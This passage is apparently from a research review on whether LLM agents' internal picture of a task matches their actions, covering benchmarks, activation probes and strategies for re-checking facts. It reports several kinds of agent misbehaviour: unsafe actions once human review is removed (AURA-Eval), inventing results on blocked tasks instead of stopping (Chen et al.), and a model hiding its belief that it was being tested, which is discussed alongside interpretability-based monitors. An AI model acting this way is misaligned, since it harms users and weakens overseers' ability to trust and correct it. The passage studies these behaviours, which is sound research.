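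The reference policy reads the same reports. Each week it updates a belief state for each process, samples about 200 possible futures and picks the cheapest order from a short menu. At the other extreme is a simple rule that tops up the stock to a fixed level and ignores every symptom. An agent's skill is its position between the two:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{cost of the simple rule} - \text{cost of the agent}}{\text{cost of the simple rule} - \text{cost of the reference}}$$

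On one seed, the simple rule cost \$9,101, the reference cost \$6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 cost \$8,539. Claude Sonnet 5 therefore saved \$562 of the \$2,169 that the reference saved over the simple rule, for a skill score of 0.26. A negative score means the agent would have done better to ignore the symptoms.

Each model ran once on each of 50 seeds. A period of trouble in one process counted as detected if the agent named it as a problem in its written rationale for an order.

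| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periods of trouble detected | 88% | 88% | 84% | 87% |
| Average delay, in weeks | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Average skill | 0.49 | 0.62 | −0.23 | −0.13 |
| Seeds on which it beat the simple rule | 40 | 42 | 28 | 21 |
| Ran out of stock, in weeks it named a real problem | 34% | 26% | 26% | 24% |
| Ran out of stock, in troubled weeks it named none | 19% | 14% | 11% | 12% |

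The models detected problems almost equally often, and the two that detected them soonest had the worst skill. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the agents fail mainly at control, meaning what they do about a problem they have recognised.

They also calculated a knowing-doing rate, the share of weeks with a correctly named problem in which the agent still ran out of stock. This rate is hard to interpret. As the last two rows of the table show, every model ran out of stock more often in weeks when it named a problem than in weeks when it missed one. This is because the worst weeks are both the easiest to notice and the hardest to get through, not because naming a problem causes shortages. A shortage can also result from an order placed weeks earlier. And an agent can avoid shortages by spending far too much, which would count as success under this measure. The two models with negative skill had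 the lowest knowing-doing rates.

In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly recognised a two-week canal closure but overspent in response. It fixed its freight rate for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered 80 more units, although 117 were already on their way and customers bought about 20 a week. Its skill on that seed was −1.45. According to Deb and Krishnan, GPT-5.4 erred the other way, for example by never fixing its freight rate on 87% of the seeds that had a price spike. But GPT-5.4 also had the highest skill, so not fixing the rate may often have been the right choice.

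Claude Sonnet 5 froze on the seed in the worked example. It recognised the port congestion and skipped an order to wait for conditions to improve. Six weeks later its shelves were empty, but it declined to order by sea because it counted the 104 units in transit as four to five weeks of cover, even though they were stuck behind the congestion it had identified. Deb and Krishnan say this run contains no detection error, which is true at Endsley's level 1. But estimating how soon the trapped stock could be sold requires projection, which is level 3, and the model seems to have been too optimistic about it. The grader checked only whether the model named the problem in its rationale, so some of what the study attributes to bad decisions may come from poor projection.

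The skill score has a similar limitation, because only the reference has the exact rates at which the processes change. An agent can identify the right problem and still misjudge how long it will last, which will make its orders more expensive. The evidence that the models noticed problems is therefore stronger than the evidence that they had a complete picture and ignored it.

### Noticing a risk without being asked

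In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) apply Endsley's levels to how agents reason about risk. They took 157 recorded agent runs in which harm could arise without any attacker, and cut each one off where the risk appeared or just before the risky action. They then produced 1,249 test items by varying one feature at a time, such as how many people the action would affect or whether anyone could review it first. In half of the items, the agent could not do what the user asked without causing the harm.

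Each of 20 models wrote its next thought and action. Three judge models labelled each thought from D0 to D3 and separately judged whether each action was safe. These examples show how the labels would apply to the database agent.

| Label | What the written thought contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | No recognition of the risk | "Next, delete the old copy." |
| D1 | The relevant fact, but no concern about it | "The backup ended at 2:00. Next, delete the old copy." |
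| D2 | A judgement that the fact is a reason for concern | "The backup is out of date, so deleting the copy is risky." |
| D3 | A specific future consequence | "Deleting the copy would lose every order since 2:00." |

Thought labels are less reliable than action labels. In a validation sample, people agreed with each other on 64% of the thought labels and 89% of the safety labels. A larger panel of five judge models matched the human label for 68% of thoughts and 79% of actions. Shang and colleagues therefore base their main claims on the actions.

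The five frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, acted unsafely on 5% to 7% of the items that had a safe way to do the task and on 27% to 40% of the items that had none. For the general open-weight models, the ranges were 12% to 22% and 58% to 83%, respectively. Agents seem much better at taking a safe route when there is one than at stopping when there isn't.

On the items without a safe route, the frontier models acted unsafely much less often when they recognised the risk. The rate of unsafe actions was roughly 13% to 22% when their thoughts had reached D2 or D3, and 66% to 80% otherwise. Merely mentioning the relevant fact (D1) did not make unsafe actions less likely. Some of this difference may arise because obvious risks are easier both to recognise and to avoid. Random labelling errors would tend to make the difference look smaller than it is.

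Across five frontier models, between 26% and 52% of each model's unsafe actions came after it had recognised the risk. In four of the five, most unsafe actions came without that recognition. Across a wider set of nine models, when more people were affected or nobody could review the action, 77% of unsafe actions had a thought at D0 or D1, and 22% followed explicit recognition of the risk.

Removing review also changed how models described the same facts. In one item, a user wants to send a marketing agency a file of customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers. In the original version, which asks the agent to check for sensitive data first, most models called the file sensitive and stopped. In the other version, the user approves sharing "standard marketing contact info" in advance and is then unavailable. All the models shown sent the file, and nearly all now described it as standard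 contact information. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 still raised privacy law. The "unsafe" label is open to dispute, since some people would consider the user's approval sufficient, but the change in description is informative either way because the file was the same.

Across all items of this kind, 52% of the actions that were safe in the original version became unsafe when review disappeared (45 of 86), compared with 18% when scale increased (14 of 78).

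These figures probably overstate how often models missed the risk, because written thoughts can be incomplete. Writing the thought may also help models avoid unsafe actions. When Shang and colleagues asked four models for an action without a written thought on 150 items, the rate of unsafe actions rose by 0.6 to 10.7 percentage points.

### Whether wrong pictures still matter

Li and colleagues, like Deb and Krishnan, find that agents usually have the relevant facts right when they act wrongly. The AURA-Eval results, however, suggest that agents' pictures need work as well as their decisions. The findings probably differ because Li and colleagues' questions direct the model to each fact, while in AURA-Eval the model has to realise for itself that the fact is important. JEV answered nearly every question correctly but needed to see its own answers before it could use them reliably, which shows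 that a model can be much better at recalling facts when asked than at using them unprompted.

With revised facts, too, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised a direct change when asked about it but often accepted the old fact when a request relied on it. If the database agent answers "the colleague has the lock" in a fork but overwrites the data in the original run, it may have tracked the lock and disregarded it, or it may have considered the lock only when asked.

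These tests also make the relevant facts easy to observe. About 70% of Li and colleagues' paired states come from three simulators in which nothing changes unless the agent changes it. The factual questions there are about things the text has reported, such as where the agent is and what it holds. In STOCKTAKE, the agent receives the symptoms of all six problems and a list of the goods in transit every week, whether or not it looks for them. The database agent gets no such report on the maintenance lock, so it has to suspect a change before it will check, and these tests don't measure whether an agent does that. When models had to get the facts from images, as in the rearranged rooms, their picture of the state was much less accurate.

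The histories are short, too. STOCKTAKE lasts 26 decisions, and the household states that Li and colleagues used to test the effect of length mostly had no more than about two dozen steps. Even so, length affected one kind of knowledge, where an object was when the agent still had to search for it. Once the history exceeded seven steps, JEV's accuracy in these cases fell from 72% to 48%, and that of Clef, another fast system, from 91% to 55%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of keeping track of which places the agent has already searched. A database migration of several hundred steps, with compactions along the way, requires much more of this kind of tracking.

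Li and colleagues also tested one decision at a time. In the simulators, programs following an expert strategy generated the histories, sometimes with random or invalid actions mixed in. The models therefore never had to continue from their own mistakes. In a live run, an agent that misreads one result may write the error into its notes and build on it for the next hundred steps.

The evidence shows that an agent can have a correct picture and still make a wrong decision. It also shows that current agents can answer most questions about recent facts stated in plain text. It doesn't show that their pictures stay accurate through long tasks in which other people change things.

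### The same separation in people

The link between knowing and doing is weak in people as well as in language models. Bakdash (2021) combined 678 estimates of the association between situation awareness and performance from 77 papers. The average correlation was 0.26, so awareness accounted for about 7% of the variation in performance. Individual estimates could plausibly lie between −0.15 and 0.60. Bakdash concludes that training or displays that improve awareness may not improve performance much.

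Researchers disagree about how strongly situation awareness is linked to performance. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, argue that a 2019 review by Endsley overstated the link by selecting statistically significant results. The more recent *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* calls the link moderate. A single correlation may also be the wrong summary. Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021), in *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*, found a curved relationship, so the same gain in awareness did not always bring the same change in performance.

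These results are a reason not to expect an agent's success to rise in proportion to the accuracy of its picture. They are less useful for estimating how many of its errors are bad decisions, because a correlation across many people and tasks can't explain individual mistakes. Researchers can't rerun a pilot's decision, because the pilot will remember the first attempt, but they can return an agent to the step before a wrong action, give it the correct fact and see whether it acts differently.

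## Reading the agent's picture from its internal activations

Freeze questions and written rationales show only what an agent puts into words, which can misrepresent what the network used to choose an action. The written maps in *Theory of Space*, for instance, seem to have left things out. Examining activations is also useful because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems with no written reasoning.

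The network represents each token of the transcript as a list of numbers, called activations, which every layer recalculates. The open model gpt-oss-20b has 2,880 activations per token at each layer. An activation probe is a small classifier that predicts a fact from activations.

### Building a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know from the activations whether the database agent takes the maintenance lock to be held. The researcher runs several hundred simulated migrations, deciding in each when the colleague takes the lock and whether the transcript shows it. Just before each action, the researcher saves the activations at the last token, often from a middle layer, and labels them "held" or "free". A linear probe then calculates

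$$p(\text{held}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ holds one weight for each activation, and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, not the language model.

The test must use migrations the probe was not trained on, because activations at consecutive steps of one run, such as 60 and 61, are nearly identical. Okcu and colleagues used a stricter test, in which they kept a fifth of their grid world's possible states out of training and tested the probe on those.

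Even then, high accuracy may reflect the probe more than the model, because a classifier with thousands of numbers to draw on can memorise a lot. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a control task to check for this. In the database example, the researcher would give each simulated company an arbitrary label by coin toss and train a second probe to predict it. If that probe does nearly as well as the one for the lock, the lock probe's accuracy is mostly memorisation. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) instead train the same kind of classifier on the raw information in the prompt as a control. If it does as well as the probe, the activations may contain only a copy of the text.

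The last step is to change the activations by adding a multiple of $w$, which pushes the probe's reading towards "held". The researcher then checks whether an agent that was about to overwrite the data now waits. For comparison, the researcher also adds a push of the same size in a random direction, since any large disturbance can change an action. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) says that probes mainly support the claim that the information is there, while edits mainly support the claim that the model uses it.

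The choice of labels affects what a probe measures. A probe trained on the true hidden state learns to predict that state as well as the activations allow, even where the agent has drawn the wrong conclusion. If the agent has read that the colleague took the lock but still treats it as free, such a probe may detect the message in the activations and output "held". Sobotka and colleagues say that their "internal beliefs" are the most accurate information a linear probe can extract. To find a false picture, it is better to train the probe on moments when the agent has just read the lock's status, so that its picture should match the truth, and to apply the probe later, when the two may differ. Even then, the probe could be responding to the word "free" in the transcript rather than to the agent's estimate of the lock's current state.

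### Othello boards and belief states

Early evidence came from the board game Othello. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves without telling it the rules or showing it a board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that probes recovered the full board from the network's activations. When the researchers edited the activations to change this board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one. Those probes were nonlinear, so they might have computed the board themselves. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that linear probes could also recover the board, provided they labelled each square "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

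*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) similarly found that, in a number puzzle, probes for whether a larger unit contained a given digit were perfectly accurate, while probes for single cells reached only 80%. In the same way, a probe for who holds the lock might fail because the network instead represents whether it is safe to write.

A list of Othello moves determines the board, so the network has no uncertainty to represent. In a case closer to the database agent's, Adam Shai and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict symbols from a random process with hidden states. A linear map from the activations recovered the correct belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. Later work found similar patterns in large language models. These processes follow fixed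 rules that the network can learn from many examples, but a migration gives the agent few chances to learn how often colleagues take locks.

### Good moves that the model did not make

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents that choose badly still represent the better choice. They had three open models cross a 5×5 grid, seeing only the four neighbouring cells, and buy products in a simulated web shop. In the grid, a linear probe predicted how far each move would leave the agent from the goal, given the obstacles found so far. In the shop, it predicted which of two products was better to click, judged by the model's average outcome over 40 continuations from each click.

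In 34% to 58% of grid states, depending on the model, the probe ranked the best move first but the model chose a worse one. In at most 1.8%, the model chose the best move but the probe ranked a worse one first. In the shop, the first mismatch occurred 40% to 44% of the time and the second 8% to 13%.

These results are good evidence that the information was available, but they don't show what caused the errors. In the grid, the probe was right in about 98% of states or more, so it was bound to be right in nearly all the states where the model went wrong. The baseline was distance to the goal, ignoring obstacles. The probe also did well where the agent had to take a detour, which that baseline can't explain, but a classifier trained on the raw map would have been a stricter control.

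The grid is also a weak test of unobserved state, because the harness wrote every explored cell into each prompt and the agent didn't have to remember anything. A separate probe recovered all 25 cells correctly in 72% to 80% of states. This shows that the models had read the map in the prompt, but it doesn't show whether they could have maintained one from memory.

Shifting the activations along the probe's direction had little consistent effect on which action the models chose. Luo and colleagues then compared activations for matched prompts, such as two that differed only in whether one cell was blocked, to learn how the activations change when the values of the moves change. Edits based on these changes altered the models' preferences more reliably, mostly in later layers. Shuffled and random edits of the same size did not reproduce this pattern.

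With this steering, success on 100 new grid maps rose from 14% to 30% for the weakest model, and from 58% to 64% and from 59% to 68% for the other two. The researchers also replaced moves into known obstacles with the best-scoring valid move, which may account for some of this gain. In the shop, average reward rose for all three models.

Okcu and colleagues had even less success with editing activations. Shifting the activations along a direction associated with the intended action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a shift in a random direction. Editing the model's written reasoning worked far better. When they added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched every time if it had been less than 70% sure, and 62.5% of the time if it had been at least 95% sure. For an agent that reasons in writing, editing that reasoning is therefore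 a more dependable test of what drives an action than any of these activation edits.

In the same experiment, the probe's accuracy depended heavily on when the activations were read. It identified the model's position to within one cell 96% of the time before the model reasoned, but only 61% of the time at the end of its reasoning. The model probably hadn't lost track of its position, since the whole grid stayed in the prompt. The activations at the last reasoning tokens may contain more information about the decision than about the position.

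### Hidden opponents

Sobotka and colleagues used three games in which some facts are hidden from the model. In one, the model repeatedly plays an opponent who chooses between two actions with fixed odds that the model isn't told. The second is a poker game, and the third is The Chameleon, in which players try to identify the one person who doesn't know a secret word. The researchers used linear probes to read the activations of three open models just before each action, and also asked the models directly.

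The probes were more accurate than the models' answers for four of the five hidden facts. The exception was the secret word, which required a cruder way of reading the activations. The comparison favours the probes somewhat, because they had learned from many games with known answers and the models had not. The control on raw information came close to the probes only for the opponent's odds, which anyone can estimate by counting past moves. It stayed near chance for the opponent's type and for the game's equilibrium (the strategies from which neither player gains by departing), so the network must have computed part of what the probes read.

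The decoded beliefs also became less responsive to new observations. At first they moved by about the right amount after each one. By round 10 of the simple game, the correlation between actual and correct updates had fallen to less than half its starting value, and the updates were too small. The same decline took only three turns in the other two games. A database agent that behaved like this would give too little weight to a late message about the lock.

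Sobotka and colleagues then calculated what the models would have earned by playing the best reply to the estimate of the opponent's odds decoded from their activations. The models would have done better in about 95% of games, and Llama 3.1 70B would have captured 96% of the possible improvement. These figures may overstate the gap between what the models knew and how they played, because the opponent's odds are the one fact that a simple classifier could read almost as well from the prompt as from the activations. The network may have held the list of past moves without ever turning it into an estimate.

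The models also failed to act on estimates they stated themselves, which is better evidence for the gap. Part of the reason was simply how the actions were labeled. The models often gave the better action a probability above 90% when it was labeled "A", but chose it much less reliably when it was labeled "B". The gap also depends on the model. For GPT-5.4 mini, it largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

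### Whether the agent needs a tool

An agent checks the lock by calling a tool, so it matters whether a model uses a tool when it needs one. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models arithmetic problems with a calculator and factual questions with a search tool. They counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. By that standard, the models made the wrong choice about whether to use the tool on 27% to 54% of the arithmetic problems and 31% to 42% of the factual questions.

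Linear probes could often predict whether the model needed the tool, though less well for factual questions. In most of the wrong choices that Cheng and colleagues traced, the probe correctly identified whether the tool was needed, but the model did the opposite. They also found that the directions for "tool needed" and "about to call a tool" were nearly perpendicular in the late layers, where the model selects its next token. This is weak evidence of a disconnect between recognizing the need and acting on it, because two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

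Forcing or blocking tool calls according to the probe's output cut Qwen3-8B's wrong choices about whether to use a tool from 42% to 9% on arithmetic and from 30% to 20% on factual questions. Most of its errors on arithmetic were unneeded uses of the calculator, which do little harm. It is less certain whether the model "knew" when it needed a tool. Harder arithmetic problems have longer numbers and more operations, so the probe may succeed by detecting the length of the problem.

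*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) partly answers the objection about difficulty. Across six models, its probe scored a task that needed a tool higher than one that didn't 89% to 96% of the time. When both tasks had the same difficulty level, it did so 83% to 96% of the time. But the training and test tasks came from the same 15 environments, so the probe could also have learned which kinds of task usually need a tool.

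### Errors, labels and new environments

A probe that is useful on average can be unreliable for judging a single step. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a probe for whether gpt-oss needed a tool flagged 74% of the steps where it did and 23% of the steps where it didn't. Suppose a probe for false pictures of the lock had the same error rates, and the database agent's picture was false at one step in twenty. Of 1,000 steps, the probe would flag 37 of the 50 with a false picture and about 220 of the other 950, so only about one flag in seven would be correct.

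Probes also need labelled examples, which are easy to get for a lock in a simulator but hard to get for a colleague's intentions. They must be retrained for each model. A probe trained on simulated migrations may learn a cue that exists only in the simulation, such as the wording of the harness's lock messages, and then fail without warning on a real company's servers. Sun and colleagues report that their probe-based method transfers well between tasks, but researchers should still keep at least one whole environment out of training, as well as individual runs.

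### Turning activations into text

A newer method needs no labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the more information the description must have preserved. For the database agent, a description could mention a fact that nobody had thought to put on the list of questions. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't write this in its output.

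The training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so a fluent sentence such as "the agent assumes the lock is free" could be partly invented. The researchers confirmed their audit findings with independent methods. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that translating activations into text was proving workable and that Anthropic was building monitors on such tools for its live systems, but that they were not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

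### When to look inside

Probes are most useful when questioning the agent could prompt it to work out an answer or alert it to a test, because they read activations from the original run, where no question is asked. If a fork answers "the colleague has the lock" while a well-tested probe indicates "free" at the same step of the original run, the agent may have formed the right picture only when asked. Probes also take little enough compute to apply at every step, and a researcher who has the model's weights can apply them to an old run by feeding the saved transcript through the model again.

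Activation probes add little when the fact is plain in the transcript and the agent reports it consistently across different wordings of the question. Outside researchers can't see the activations of most commercial models. Probes also can't reveal a change that left no trace in what the agent observed.

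## Testing whether the agent knows when to look again

If a colleague takes the maintenance lock and nothing in the transcript shows it, the database agent cannot infer who holds the lock, but it can find out with one command. When an agent can look things up, knowing which facts may be out of date and checking them before acting often matters more than having every fact right. An agent can lose orders because of one wrong fact it never doubts, but ten wrong facts will do little harm if it checks each one just before relying on it.

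Questions in the style of SPAM prompt the agent to look, whereas a working agent has to decide for itself when to look. Checking everything before every action is impractical, because a test restore of the backup may take hours, a colleague may not answer at once, and every command uses a step and lengthens the transcript. Even a quick, easy check can do harm at the wrong time. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026), forcing agents to look again raised their success rate by 13 percentage points when their observations were two steps out of date, but lowered it by 9 points when their observations were current.

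### Designing the test

The test needs facts that change at known rates, a limit on the number of checks, and simple checking policies to compare the agent with. Suppose the agent keeps track of ten facts. Eight never change, and each of the other two has a 5% chance of changing at every step. The agent may check one fact every ten steps. In the long run, if values never change back, four policies would give these results:

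| Which facts the policy checks | Changing facts right | All facts right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 80% |
| One at random | 17% | 83% |
| All ten in turn | 20% | 84% |
| The two changing facts in turn | 64% | 93% |

The last policy is the ideal for an agent that knows the rates but can't see the changes happen. An agent that gets 50% of the changing facts right is 70% of the way from random to ideal checking. A program that can see which facts the agent has wrong would do better than the ideal policy, but no agent could be expected to match it.

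The researcher can tell the agent the rates of change, which tests whether it plans its checks well, or leave them out, which also tests whether it has a sense of how fast things change. When the rates are unknown, people's judgement can serve as the standard. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025), annotators read conversations with timestamps and decide whether the agent should answer at once or use its tool again. In one example, a student's grade was still pending when the agent last looked, so checking again makes sense after a week but not after a few seconds.

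The researcher should also include a sham check, in which the agent makes the query but doesn't see the result. In the experiment with outdated observations, a sham check raised success by 10 percentage points, nearly as much as a real one, and it rescued eight of the ten tasks that the real check rescued. Telling the agent to plan again without making a query added only 1.5 points. The sample was small (the percentages imply 67 tasks), but most of the benefit apparently did not come from the information the query returned. Without the sham check, the researchers could have attributed the whole gain to the agent having a more accurate picture.

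### What the database agent should check first

If the agent would otherwise act on its old reading, the value of a check is the expected loss it prevents:

$$\text{value of a check} = \big[1-(1-r)^n\big] \times L$$

Here $r$ is the chance that the fact changes in any one step, $n$ is the number of steps since the agent last read it, and $L$ is the loss from acting on a wrong reading. Suppose the database agent has reached step 60 and is about to overwrite some data. The values of $r$ and $L$ below are illustrative.

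| Fact | Last reading | Chance of change per step | Chance the agent is wrong | Loss if wrong | Value of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance lock | Free, 50 steps ago | 2% | 64% | 100 | 64 |
| Condition of the backup file | Never read, assumed intact | – | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| Disk space | Enough, 20 steps ago | 0.5% | 10% | 30 | 3 |
| Backup status | Finished, 50 steps ago | 0% | 0% | 1,000 | 0 |

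The agent should check the lock first. It doesn't need to check the backup's status again, even though a mistake there would be among the most serious, because a finished backup stays finished. Testing whether the backup file is intact is a separate check, which is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 10 points. The order changes as readings age. One step after the agent reads the lock, checking it again is worth only 2 points, so the agent should check the disk before the lock.

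The formula overstates the value of a check for an agent that would have waited anyway. In the earlier lock example, the agent gains 10 points for going ahead when the lock is free, loses 100 for going ahead when it is held, and gets 0 for waiting. Without a new check, the best policy is to go ahead during the first four steps after the reading and to wait from the fifth. For an agent that follows this policy, a check is worth most at the fifth step, when it is worth 9 points. By the fiftieth step it is worth only 3.6, because the agent will probably find the lock held and have to wait anyway. The 64 points in the table apply to an agent that would have trusted the old reading, which is also the agent least likely to check.

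### EnvProbe

Song and Cai built EnvProbe, a method for choosing checks. Each check reveals the true value of one fact and takes one step. They tested EnvProbe in three small simulated worlds. In ObjectStateWorld, objects move and locks change state. In GraphNavWorld, the agent travels through a network whose connections change. They call these two worlds spatial. In the third, ToolDAGWorld, which is procedural, the agent uses interdependent tools whose states change.

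Before each action, EnvProbe scores every fact by adding four numbers between 0 and 1:

- how important the fact is to the task
- how directly the next action depends on it
- how long ago the agent last verified it, with the maximum reached after ten steps
- how unsure the agent says it is

If the highest-scoring fact is above a threshold and the agent has checks left, the agent checks it and plans again. The score doesn't account for how fast each fact changes. If the lock and the finished backup matter equally to the next action, and the agent is equally sure of both, they get the same score ten steps after the agent last verified them, even though only the lock could have changed.

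The table shows how much of the agent's picture was right at the end of ToolDAGWorld, averaged over 220 runs.

| How the agent chose its checks | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| At regular intervals | 31.3% |
| EnvProbe, all four signals | 43.1% |
| Without importance | 27.1% |
| Without the link to the next action | 31.0% |
| Without age | 40.5% |
| Without stated uncertainty | 48.8% |
| Importance and link to the next action only | 49.1% |

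Most of the benefit came from knowing which facts mattered to the task. Age helped a little, and the agent's stated uncertainty made the final picture less accurate. But without stated uncertainty, task success fell from 20.5% to 8.2%. Song and Cai attribute this to a trade-off, since every check takes a step away from the task. They derive an upper limit on the chance of success:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) \le \frac{\eta\,(H-P)}{K}$$

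$H$ is the number of steps available, $P$ the number of checks, $K$ the number of useful actions the task requires, and $\eta$ the highest chance that any one action is useful. If a task requires 10 useful actions in 20 steps and $\eta$ is 0.6, eight checks limit the chance of success to 72%. If those checks raise $\eta$ to 0.8, the limit rises to 96%, so checking can also make up for the steps it uses. The trade-off may not fully explain the drop in success, because removing a signal also changes how often the total passes the threshold.

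An agent that uses only its stated uncertainty to choose what to check cannot find the errors it is confident in. If it is confident in eight of its ten wrong beliefs, it can correct at most two. How much this matters depends on the agent's calibration, and the results varied by world. In GraphNavWorld, choosing checks by uncertainty alone corrected a wrong belief with 46% of the allowed checks, compared with 91% for EnvProbe. In ObjectStateWorld, the figures were 75% for uncertainty and 31% for EnvProbe.

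The evidence for EnvProbe as a whole is weaker than its abstract suggests. In the spatial worlds, its final accuracy was 34.1%. An agent that checked at regular intervals scored 30.3%, but one that never checked scored 38.7%, and even a program that knew which beliefs were wrong reached only 36.4%. Either these figures come from different sets of runs or the agent learned more by acting than by checking. In ToolDAGWorld, where EnvProbe had its largest gain, its recorded share of useful checks was zero. Song and Cai attribute this to a limitation of the scoring, but the source of the gain remains unclear.

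All these runs used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, as the agent. Even with the best set of signals, less than half of its final picture was right. The experiment is more useful as a test design than as a guide to how current agents behave.

### Newer models look early and then stop

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, in a grid world that changes during the game. The agent has to collect three key fragments and leave through a door. It always sees the cells near it and can use energy to see further or to reveal hidden cells. Hazards spread, conditions for movement change every 25 steps, and the game moves the agent somewhere else every 50 steps. The instructions warn that the world may change.

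The GPT and Gemini models did most of their looking in the first few steps. After that, they mostly moved and rarely looked. GPT-5 mini looked the most at the start and needed the fewest steps in the games it won. On the largest grid, its wins took 42 steps on average, compared with 85 for GPT-5.2. It won 30% of its 50 games on that grid and GPT-5.2 won 26% of its 50, which is too small a difference to show that either model is better.

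This pattern would be a mistake for the database agent, whose early readings go out of date. In the grid it may be partly sensible, because the agent has less left to discover as the game goes on and its energy is limited. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka don't compare the models with an ideal policy, so their results don't show how many later looks would have been worth the energy. In a separate experiment with the other disturbances switched off, the average number of times GPT-5 mini spent energy to reveal cells rose from 0 to 2.6 as the share of hidden cells grew. However, hidden cells have their own symbol on the map, whereas an outdated reading of the lock looks the same as a current one.

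### Obstacles that appear during the work

An agent's picture also includes whether its task is still possible. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) turned feasible programming and customer-service tasks into versions that no agent could properly complete. One version requires eleven lost records when only five ever existed. In some versions the obstacle is visible from the start. In others, which they call traps, it appears only during the work, for example when the agent opens an order and finds that it belongs to someone else. The right response is to stop and report the obstacle.

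GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 blocked programming tasks, but it also stopped, gave the correct reason and avoided inventing a result in only 26. Chen and colleagues then used an automated search to improve the harness, rewarding both stopping on blocked tasks and completing feasible ones. Even with the best harness it found, the agent responded properly to only 44% of traps in programming and 24% in customer service. For obstacles visible earlier, the rates were 65% to 97% in programming and 67% to 68% in customer service. The agent failed on all 11 customer-service traps that the search had not used, both with the original harness and with the two improved ones.

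These samples are small. The programming set had only nine traps, and eleven failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 28%. The traps show that an agent can fail to revise its plan even after the work has revealed an obstacle, but the score doesn't distinguish agents that missed the evidence from agents that saw it and continued anyway. The traps don't test whether an agent knows when to look again, because the obstacle was there from the start and a routine step of the work reveals it.

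Training an agent to be suspicious can also make it fail at feasible tasks. When Chen and colleagues selected a harness only for how well it stopped on blocked tasks, success on new feasible customer-service tasks fell from 59% to 28%. A neutral request to reconsider was more selective in customer service, where it corrected 58% of wrong judgements about whether a task was possible and overturned only 2.5% of right ones, although some agents gathered new evidence before answering again. In programming, it turned none of the initial failures into proper responses.

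### Keeping a record of the current state

An agent can only judge which facts may be out of date if it keeps track of them. Several systems maintain a separate account of the current state for the agent to act on. StateMem, for example, keeps explicit records of revised facts. Agent-BRACE (Singh and colleagues) and PoS, the system in *Beyond Memory*, write their accounts in words, while the system in *LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores its account as lists of numbers. In ReBel, the method from *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agent states its beliefs before each action, and training rewards beliefs that later observations confirm.

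| System | How the record changes | Gain over the strongest baseline, in percentage points | Measure of the picture's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-BRACE | A trained model rewrites a list of claims, each with a certainty label, after every observation | 13.3 with the smaller model and 5.3 with the larger, averaged over three text games | A judge model compares claims with the true state |
| PoS | The agent proposes changes, a second component looks for contradictions, and the agent revises | 1.5 to 16.4 on four benchmarks with three models | None in the main results, which report task success |
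| LAMB | A trained network updates one shared state and several competing hypotheses, favouring those that predicted the latest result | 0.03 to 22.0 on four benchmarks, among models trained for the tasks | Only whether it retains past observations |
| ReBel | The agent restates a set of true-or-false beliefs at every step | 7.1 in a simulated household and 7.7 in a web shop | Agreement with later observations, used for training; the main results report task success |

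Singh and colleagues report a 14.5-point gain for their smaller model over the strongest baseline of one type, but another baseline did better. LAMB's comparison also includes only models trained for the tasks. In the simulated household, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 97.5% of the time with the full history and no special training, compared with 92.5% for LAMB.

Only Agent-BRACE's evaluation gives much evidence about whether the record was true. The judge model rated at least 95% of the claims labelled "confirmed" as true. It also rated 68% of those labelled "unknown" as true early on and 54% later, so Agent-BRACE was often more doubtful than it needed to be. The same judge model also supplied rewards during training, so these figures may overstate its accuracy. Using LAMB's record, a simple classifier could pick out an earlier observation from four options 98% of the time after eight further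 steps. This tests memory, and a system could pass it while wrongly believing that the lock is still free.

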